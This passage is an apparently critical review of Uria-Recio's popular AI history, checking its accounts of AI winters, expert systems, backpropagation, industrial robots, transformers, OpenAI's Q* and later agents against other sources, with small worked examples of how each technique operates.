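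DARPA continued to fund some AI research, including a large programme on speech recognition that ran until 1976. That year, Harpy, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, met the programme's target of understanding connected speech with a vocabulary of a thousand words. From 1973, the US National Institutes of Health also funded a computer at Stanford for medical AI. There, Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections and recommended antibiotics. In a test published in 1979, specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of the five Stanford faculty members tested.

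In 1972, Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel created Prolog in Marseille, using ideas from Robert Kowalski at Edinburgh. Prolog is a programming language based on logic. A programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer searches for a proof of whatever the user asks. In 1977, David Warren and his colleagues produced a fast version in Edinburgh, where Lighthill's report had done the most damage.

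The word "stopped" is hard to defend given Haigh's numbers. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, when one in eleven ACM members belonged to it. Nearly a thousand people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association for AI in 1979.

These figures measure interest, however, and interest can grow while grants shrink. Haigh also uses the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books, which would rise if many authors were attacking the field. He accepts that the best-known laboratories suffered, and a summary of his interview with the podcast network TWiT calls this a funding "frost". Researchers at those laboratories were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so people came to see their bad decade as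 the whole field's. On this evidence, Britain had an AI winter and a few American laboratories had a hard time, but AI research as a whole grew. Uria-Recio repeats a common version of the story and exaggerates it by writing that "everything stopped".

### How an expert system works

Some of the most important work of the 1970s led directly to the boom described in chapter 6. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who worked at Stanford, argued that a program needs knowledge more than clever reasoning. His first expert system, Dendral, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. "Knowledge engineers" built later systems by interviewing a specialist, writing down rules, running them on test cases and returning to the specialist when the answers were wrong.

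A system for diagnosing a car that will not start might have three rules:

1. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, replace it.
3. If the battery is flat and no more than five years old, recharge it and test the alternator.

A separate program, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts. Suppose a car's engine does not turn, its headlights are dim and its battery is seven years old. The first rule applies, so the program adds "the battery is flat" to its list of facts. The second rule then applies, and the system recommends a new battery. It can also justify the advice by listing the rules it used. MYCIN also applied rules to facts, but it worked in the opposite direction, starting from a possible diagnosis and looking for rules and facts that would support it.

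If the real fault is a corroded cable, the engine and headlights behave just as they would with a flat battery, and the system recommends a new battery without qualification. If the starter motor has failed and the headlights are bright, no rule applies and the system gives no answer. A mechanic would use a general understanding of electricity, which the three rules do not contain. Someone could add a rule about corroded cables, but it might conflict with an existing rule that applies to the same car, so each addition means checking the old rules again.

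Uncertain evidence was another problem. AI100 attributes the field's troubles in the 1980s partly to too much reliance on true-or-false logic. MYCIN's designers had tried to handle uncertainty by giving each conclusion a number for the strength of its support. If two rules supported a diagnosis with strengths *a* and *b*, the combined strength was *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. The formula is convenient, but it can count the same evidence twice when two rules depend on related symptoms.

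### Boom and collapse

The most prominent commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders into complete specifications for DEC's computers. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and one veteran recalled that new ones seemed to appear every week.

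Governments also invested heavily. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a plan for advanced computers that relied heavily on Prolog, and Feigenbaum warned Americans that they would lose the computer industry as they had lost television manufacturing. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a self-driving military vehicle.

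Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, warned at a conference in 1984 that excessive expectations could end in disaster. In his worst case, DARPA's vehicles would not drive, Japan would give up, the start-ups would fail and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow nuclear war. The phrase is about a decade younger than the "first" winter. Much of his forecast came true, and DARPA dropped the vehicle project at the end of 1987.

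In the podcast's description of chapter 6, Uria-Recio says expert systems failed because they adapted poorly and relied on expensive specialised hardware. The first reason is sound, as the corroded cable shows. Haigh adds a third, the cost of maintenance. Firms that had bought expert systems to save on human experts needed AI specialists to maintain them, and these specialists were scarce and well paid. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, a team few other companies could afford.

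Computer scientists tried to give AI systems the general knowledge they lacked. Doug Lenat started the Cyc project to write down everyday common sense, which he estimated would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc now contains some 30 million rules, but Lenat never achieved his aim of a system that could learn everything else by reading.

The hardware explanation is weaker. Most AI programs were written in Lisp, which McCarthy had invented in 1958. Lisp programs constantly check what type of data they are handling and reclaim memory they have finished with, and ordinary computers of the time did this slowly. Symbolics and Lisp Machines, two companies that grew out of MIT, therefore sold workstations with processors designed for Lisp. These workstations could cost around $100,000 each. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun ran Lisp well and were far cheaper. They also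 improved every year, because their makers could spread the cost of new chips over a much larger market. Lisp Machines went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

This ruined the manufacturers, but it should have helped anyone who wanted to use an expert system, since the same software could now run on a cheaper machine. XCON had never needed a Lisp machine and ran on DEC's own general-purpose computers. The collapse of the hardware market added to the pessimism about AI and explains much of the lost investment, but the cost of keeping the rules up to date better explains why customers gave up on expert systems. The description names no people, not even Feigenbaum, and it also leaves out governments, which is odd given how much weight Uria-Recio put on them in explaining the 1970s.

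The description also applies the phrase "a period known as the 'Second AI Winter'" to the whole rise and fall of expert systems in the 1980s. The rise was a boom, and the winter began only in the late 1980s. This is probably the summariser's mistake, because expert systems and the winter are listed separately in the chapter title, "Expert Systems and the Second AI Winter".

### Two winters or three

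Uria-Recio told TheAIML that there had already been three AI winters and that more were likely. The usual count is two, roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. Henry Kautz, an American computer scientist, also counts two in his 2020 lecture *The Third AI Summer*, which refers to the present as the third summer. Uria-Recio may have confused the number of summers with that of winters.

He may also have had a later downturn in mind. In his chapter title, the slump of the late 1980s is the second, so a third would have to come later, perhaps when the dot-com boom ended in 2000, an event one reader remembered from the book. But Haigh treats the years from the late 1980s to about 2010 as one long winter, which would include any slump after 2000. By 2010, authors mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, and between 1995 and 2010 nobody won a Turing Award for work in the field.

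AI100, following Nils Nilsson, names only one AI winter, from the mid-1980s, and Haigh also accepts only one. Even that winter was not worldwide, since South Korean funding for AI rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The number depends on which funders a historian considers, but none of these counts reaches three.

### Backpropagation

Uria-Recio credits backpropagation, which he places in the 1980s, with the revival of neural networks. The method addressed an old criticism of these networks. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns. Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a network with one layer of adjustable connections cannot learn certain easy tasks, such as reporting whether exactly one of two switches is on. A network with an extra layer can do this,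 but researchers lacked a good way to train one. As late as 1983, Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her AI textbook because, in her view, no attempt to train one from a random start had met with any success.

The problem is to decide how much each connection contributed to a wrong answer. Take a network with one input *x*, one unit in the middle and one output *y*. The first connection has strength *w*₁ and the second *w*₂, so *y* = *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x*. If *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 2, the output is 1. Suppose that the correct answer *t* is 2. The usual measure of error is

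E = ½(y − t)²

Calculus shows how fast E changes with each connection:

- for *w*₂: (*y* − *t*) × *w*₁ × *x* = −0.5
- for *w*₁: (*y* − *t*) × *w*₂ × *x* = −2

Both figures are negative, so strengthening either connection reduces the error. Moving each by a tenth of its figure gives *w*₂ = 2.05 and *w*₁ = 0.7, and the output rises to 1.435. The figure for *w*₁ is the output error multiplied by *w*₂, which amounts to passing the error back along the second connection. In a larger network the computer repeats this layer by layer, and one backward sweep gives the adjustment for every connection. The units in a real network also apply a curved or stepped function to their inputs, because otherwise several layers could do no more than one. Backpropagation requires a function smooth enough for calculus, which rules out the abrupt on-off switch in Rosenblatt's units.

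Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general procedure behind backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis as a way of tracking rounding errors in long calculations, without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it for training models in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks, but few people noticed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a short paper in *Nature* showing that backpropagation lets the units in the middle of a network learn useful features of the data that nobody has specified. That paper persuaded other researchers to try the method. Hinton has since said that press reports crediting him with inventing it are wrong.

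The description is therefore right that the 1980s were important, but imprecise in calling them the time of the method's "development". Backpropagation also did not end the winter by itself. AI100 attributes the recovery of the 1990s to cheaper hardware, statistical methods and data from the internet. According to a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, neural networks did not initially drive AI's turn to probability, and their revival was mostly called machine learning. Researchers had renamed their projects, much as Drew McDermott had predicted.

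## Industrial robots, machine learning and generative AI

Factories began using robots in 1961, almost twenty years before expert systems reached offices, and the first robots used no AI. Uria-Recio covers robots in his second history, which is about the body.

### Analog and symbolic robots

In *The Great Debate*, Uria-Recio sorts early robots by whether they used analog or symbolic logic. The best-known analog robots were the "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built in Bristol in the late 1940s. Each had two vacuum tubes, a light sensor and a switch that closed when its shell bumped into something. It drove towards a moderate light, turned away from a strong one and worked its way round obstacles. Its sensors controlled its motors almost directly, without a map or a plan.

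Shakey, the Californian robot, kept a description of its surroundings as a set of logical statements. Its planning program, STRIPS, held a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it required and the statements it would make true or false. For example, the robot could push a box from A to B only if both the robot and the box were at A. The program then replaced the two statements placing them at A with two placing them at B. STRIPS searched for a chain of actions that ended in the goal. Freddy, the other symbolic robot in the chapter, came from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. By 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, it could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

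In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks led a movement called "Nouvelle AI" that rejected this kind of planning. He built his robots' control systems in layers. The lowest layer might avoid collisions, the next might make the robot wander, and a third might send it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones. Uria-Recio treats this as a revival of analog logic, which is misleading because Brooks's robots ran on digital processors. They did resemble the tortoises in having no central model of the world.

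The chapter ends by explaining why Nouvelle AI fell out of favour and why symbolic logic still dominates robotics, but both claims are open to question. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 with a control system in the Nouvelle AI tradition, and went on to sell tens of millions of them. Many robots still follow written programs and plan their routes much as Shakey did. But in July 2023, seven months before the book came out, Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a neural network that turns a camera image and a written instruction directly into movements of a robot arm. This approach belongs to neither side of the debate that Uria-Recio describes, and it was already attracting most of the research.

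### From Unimate to da Vinci

Chapter 12 begins its account of industry with the Unimate arm. Gasparetto and Scalera, engineers at the University of Udine, also start their history of industrial robots with the Unimate, and they credit George Devol and Joseph Engelberger with designing and building it. Devol and Engelberger's company, Unimation, installed the first Unimate at a General Motors factory in New Jersey in 1961.

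The Unimate belongs on neither side of the debate in chapter 11. According to Brooks, it had analog controls for its hydraulics but only recorded a sequence of positions and repeated them, without making any decisions, because computers were too expensive for a commercial robot. According to AMT, an American trade association for manufacturing technology, a worker prepared it for a job by setting switches, timers and motion controls at each position. The robot stored the result on a magnetic drum, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Unimate was therefore an automaton of the kind Torres Quevedo had described fifty years earlier. Its advantage over other factory machinery was that a new job needed only a new recording.

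According to the Computer History Museum, the Unimate's early jobs at General Motors were moving hot die castings and welding parts onto car bodies. The castings came first, and large-scale welding followed at the end of the decade. The museum also says Unimation's arms eventually became accurate to one ten-thousandth of an inch. That is hard to believe of a hydraulic arm, since good modern factory robots return to a position with an error several times larger.

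The Stanford Arm, which Victor Scheinman designed in the late 1960s, took its orders from a minicomputer. The computer had to work out which joint angles would bring the hand to a given point. For a flat arm with two links of lengths *a* and *b*, and a hand at the point (*x*, *y*), the angle θ at the elbow satisfies

cos θ = (x² + y² − a² − b²) / 2ab

If both links are one metre long and the hand must reach the point (1, 1), cos θ is 0 and the elbow bends by 90 degrees. Scheinman arranged the Stanford Arm's six joints so that a computer could still solve the equations exactly. A program could therefore send the hand to a position nobody had recorded in advance, such as that of a part a camera had just found. The description of chapter 12 understates this advance by presenting the Stanford Arm as a refinement of the Unimate.

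Unimation bought Scheinman's company, Vicarm, in the 1970s and used his designs for the PUMA, a smaller arm for assembly work that General Motors had asked for. AMT credits the purchase with bringing digital code to Unimation's robots. But ASEA, a Swedish firm, had been selling an electric arm with a microprocessor since 1974. A history that goes straight from Unimate to PUMA therefore makes the industry look more American than it was. Gasparetto and Scalera also cover parallel robots, in which several light arms move one small platform at high speed. The description of chapter 12 omits parallel robots, although they now pack a good deal of the world's food.

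Uria-Recio then discusses collaborative robots, or cobots, which work beside people without a safety cage. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented the term in the 1990s for a device that guided a worker's hands while the worker supplied the force. Most later cobots are ordinary lightweight robot arms that limit their own speed and force and stop when they hit something.

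His last example, the da Vinci surgical system, received American approval for general surgery in 2000. A surgeon at a console moves two hand controls, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale, with tremor filtered out. The system fits a history of robots as extensions of the human body, but it makes no decisions of its own and draws very little on AI.

### Japan's lead

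*Going Through The Motions* (Smith, 2018) describes the robot arm as hard to sell in the United States, where it was invented. Unimation licensed its technology to Kawasaki in 1968, and Japanese manufacturers soon overtook American ones. The Computer History Museum notes that few of the American companies that entered the field in the 1970s survived.

The usual explanations for Japan's lead in industrial robots are labour shortages, long-term investment and culture. The labour shortage fits the dates well, since unemployment was a little over 1% in the late 1960s and factories could not find enough workers. There is also good evidence for long-term investment. In 1980 robot makers and insurers set up a leasing company, with help from cheap public loans, so that small firms could use robots without buying them. Culture is much harder to test. Friendly robots in Japanese comics may have helped,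 but large Japanese firms also rarely dismissed permanent staff, which gave workers less reason to object to robots. Japanese statistics also counted simple manipulators that American ones left out, so the lead was smaller than it looked.

Japan's lead has since shrunk. More than 405,000 industrial robots were installed in Asia in 2022, according to AMT, including about 290,000 in China and 50,000 in Japan. Japanese firms still make a little under half of the world's industrial robots, so the museum's statement that they make most of them is out of date.

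Uria-Recio told TheAIML that Japan now faces a choice between immigration and humanoid labour. The current labour shortage is caused by an ageing population and is felt most in care homes, shops and building sites, where fixed robot arms are of little use. So far Japan has mostly chosen immigration. It had about 2.3 million foreign workers in October 2024, a record at the time, while humanoids were doing hardly any paid work.

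### Machine learning and the dot-com boom

In the history of the mind, machine learning takes over in the 1990s. One reader of Uria-Recio remembered the book's account of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Scry AI's *The Second AI Winter and Resurgence of AI Between 1980-2010*, a chapter of another popular history, opens with the same match. Kasparov thought that Deep Blue had shown "a very human sense of danger" in the second game. But the computer learned very little, and its win was a late success for search, the method of the Logic Theorist. It worked mainly by examining some 200 million positions a second and scoring them by criteria that its designers had chosen with help from grandmasters.

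Recommendation algorithms are a better example of machine learning. One common method gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results. If a customer's numbers are 0.9 for comedy and 0.2 for horror, and a film's are 4 and 1, the prediction is 0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them until its predictions match the ratings customers have already given, so nobody chooses the numbers or labels them "comedy".

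Voice assistants came after the 1990s and 2000s. Apple launched Siri in 2011, and *Talking to machines*, a review by the Cambridge engineer Young, credits Siri and Google Now with finally bringing speech recognition into the mainstream. O'Reilly's *Deep learning revolutionizes conversational AI* reports that a switch to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, cut the error rate by more than 25% in relative terms. A system that had misheard 20 words in a hundred would then mishear fewer than 15. Apple released Siri before making that switch, so Siri first relied on older statistical methods.

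The Goodreads reviewer who liked the links Uria-Recio drew with the dot-com boom and the 2008 crisis also praised his explanation of why self-driving cars appeared when they did. The reviewer does not repeat the argument, but readers can check the history.

The book's link between the dot-com boom and machine learning is sound. The boom left behind cheap network capacity and companies such as Amazon and Google, which had both a commercial use for machine learning and the data to train it. The boom also made possible ImageNet, the most important dataset of the next decade. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues collected its pictures from the web and paid tens of thousands of people to label them through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service named after the fake chess automaton.

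The link with 2008 is much weaker. Interest rates near zero after the crisis probably made investors more patient with start-ups that lost money, including those working on self-driving cars, but the technology was older than the crisis. DARPA, which had dropped its autonomous vehicle in 1987, offered a prize in 2004 for a driverless race across the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered about seven of the 142 miles. In 2005, Stanley, a car from Stanford, finished a 132-mile course and won. Its lasers found smooth ground close to the car, and its software used those patches to learn what drivable ground looked like in images from its camera, which had a much longer range. Google hired several of the researchers and began its own project in January 2009, too soon for a changed investment climate to have been the reason.

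Uria-Recio told the interviewer that newer companies train their cars on synthetic data because they lack Google's years of driving data, which is broadly right. He also argued that training on synthetic data contributes to the erosion of truth by making it nearly impossible to tell reality from fabrication, but this confuses two separate issues. An unrealistic simulated street may make a car drive badly, but it doesn't deceive people the way a faked video of a politician does.

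### ImageNet, AlphaGo and the transformer

Specialists usually date the present era from the ImageNet competition of 2012. Entrants sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses per photograph. AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

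In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Go has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's method, so AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It improved both by playing against itself.

The transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is the design behind ChatGPT. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word in the passage is, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends in information from the other words accordingly. With scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the weight of word *i* is

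wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", if a transformer scores the relevance of "trophy" to "it" as 2 and that of "suitcase" as 0, "trophy" gets 88% of the weight shared between the two. Earlier language networks processed words one at a time, but a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which made it practical to train on a large part of the internet.

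A history of this length surely covers some of this in chapters 7 and 8, but the descriptions of the chapters on either side do not mention any of the three. In his interview with TheAIML, Uria-Recio mentioned AlphaGo only to say that its "founder" had written a book about controlling AI called "The Coming". He evidently meant Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and *The Coming Wave* (2023). Google bought DeepMind in 2014, two years before AlphaGo's victory.

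The descriptions of the later chapters mention robots and products but no researchers. By contrast, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber focuses almost entirely on researchers in his *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), in which he tries to correct the usual account of who deserves credit. He traces deep learning to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained networks with several layers in Ukraine in 1965. He points out that DanNet, a network from his own laboratory, won image recognition contests in 2011, before AlexNet, and that he published a relative of the transformer in 1991.

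Much of this chronology is correct, and the Ukrainians deserve more attention than they get. But Schmidhuber is a party to the dispute, and he tends to treat the first publication of an idea as what matters. AlexNet changed what other researchers did because it won by a wide margin on a much larger problem. The people who built ChatGPT worked from the 2017 paper, whether or not earlier work had anticipated it.

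Schmidhuber is unexpectedly close to Uria-Recio in emphasizing linear regression. He regards the method, which Gauss and Legendre developed around 1800, as the earliest neural network because, like later networks, it adjusts weights to reduce an error.

### ChatGPT, Bard and Q*

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google followed with Bard in March 2023. Both learned from enormous numbers of examples to predict the next fragment of text, and were then trained further on people's judgements of their answers. Google renamed Bard "Gemini" on 8 February 2024, ten days before *Machines of Tomorrow* came out, so the book was already slightly out of date on this point.

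His explanations of how such systems work are uneven. He told the interviewer that a call-centre algorithm that keeps failing to satisfy customers may retrain itself under stress, forming "shortcuts" in its neural network that amount to emotions. Such a network's connections normally stay fixed while it is in use, and engineers decide when to retrain it. Machine learning researchers use "shortcuts" to mean superficial clues, as when a program recognises cows by the grass around them. His argument does not help to answer the serious question of whether an AI could have feelings.

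He also described Anthropic as a language model whose every action must follow a constitution. Anthropic is a company, and it trains its model, Claude, with a written set of principles that influence Claude's behaviour but do not guarantee it. He said that OpenAI would spend 20% of its budget on controlling superintelligence, but OpenAI's promise, made in July 2023, concerned computing power rather than money. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this work in May 2024.

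The history reaches its end in chapter 9, with a rumour. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that some staff had been alarmed by a project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems. OpenAI did not explain the name, and outsiders guessed. In reinforcement learning, Q* is the standard symbol for the value of an action to someone who acts as well as possible from then on. In the simplest case,

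Q*(s, a) = r + γ × (the best Q* available in the next situation)

where *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *r* the immediate reward and γ a discount for delay. If a move earns nothing now but leads to a position worth 10, and γ is 0.9, the move is worth 9. Others were reminded of A*, a method of finding the shortest route that Nils Nilsson and two colleagues had developed for Shakey.

Uria-Recio considers links between OpenAI's Q* project and reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms (which breed better solutions by varying and selecting earlier ones) and synthetic data. Reinforcement learning was a good guess. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the project had become "Strawberry", and that September OpenAI released o1, which press reports connected with the project. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem in writing before answering. On a qualifying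 exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the company's previous model. OpenAI has never published a full account of Q*, and nothing is known to connect it with genetic algorithms. Synthetic data played a part, at least loosely, because a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts.

The retitled edition of the book appeared in the same month as o1, but the podcast episode on chapter 9, from 18 December 2024, still presents Q* as a "potential AI breakthrough" surrounded by theories.

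Uria-Recio also proposes that general AI will need video and other sensory data, which a program could use to build a "world model", an internal picture of how its surroundings behave. Researchers have pursued this vigorously, but the biggest advances of the next two years came from reasoning in text and code.

### After early 2024

A reader in late 2026 would first notice that these reasoning models are missing. By July 2025, experimental ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since solved major open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Nothing in chapter 9's list of research areas suggests that AI would change mathematics so early.

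The other large gap is agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent chooses an action, such as searching a website or running a program, reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. Reliability matters far more here than in a conversation. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. Agents became useful for long jobs as models made fewer errors and became better at detecting them. In the book's terms, agents belong with Shakey, which also planned, acted and checked the outcome. But they need no body, which fits poorly with the book's prediction that mind and machine will come together in robots and cyborgs.

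In his interview with TheAIML, Uria-Recio compared AI with cryptocurrencies and expected further AI winters. None had come by late 2026, although many people were worried about one. Chatham House's *Is the AI boom about to bust?* (2026), a podcast episode from August, puts spending on AI, data centres and advanced chips at $2.6 trillion, calls AI a "money pit" for the largest technology companies and asks whether a crash could damage whole economies.

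Such a crash would not necessarily be an AI winter. Today's doubts, unlike those of the 1970s and 1980s, are mainly about whether revenue can ever justify the cost, and the technology has improved faster than most people expected in 2024. The dot-com crash may be a better comparison, since investors lost fortunes after 2000 but the internet kept growing. Uria-Recio could still be right about the money, but he gave no date for the next winter, so his prediction is hard to disprove.

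He was equally careful about artificial general intelligence. The book gives no date for it, because "no one knows", and he expected many advances over the coming decades. That caution was reasonable, and it kept him from making failed forecasts like Simon's. His statement in the same interview that "we remain far from achieving" general intelligence is less convincing now.
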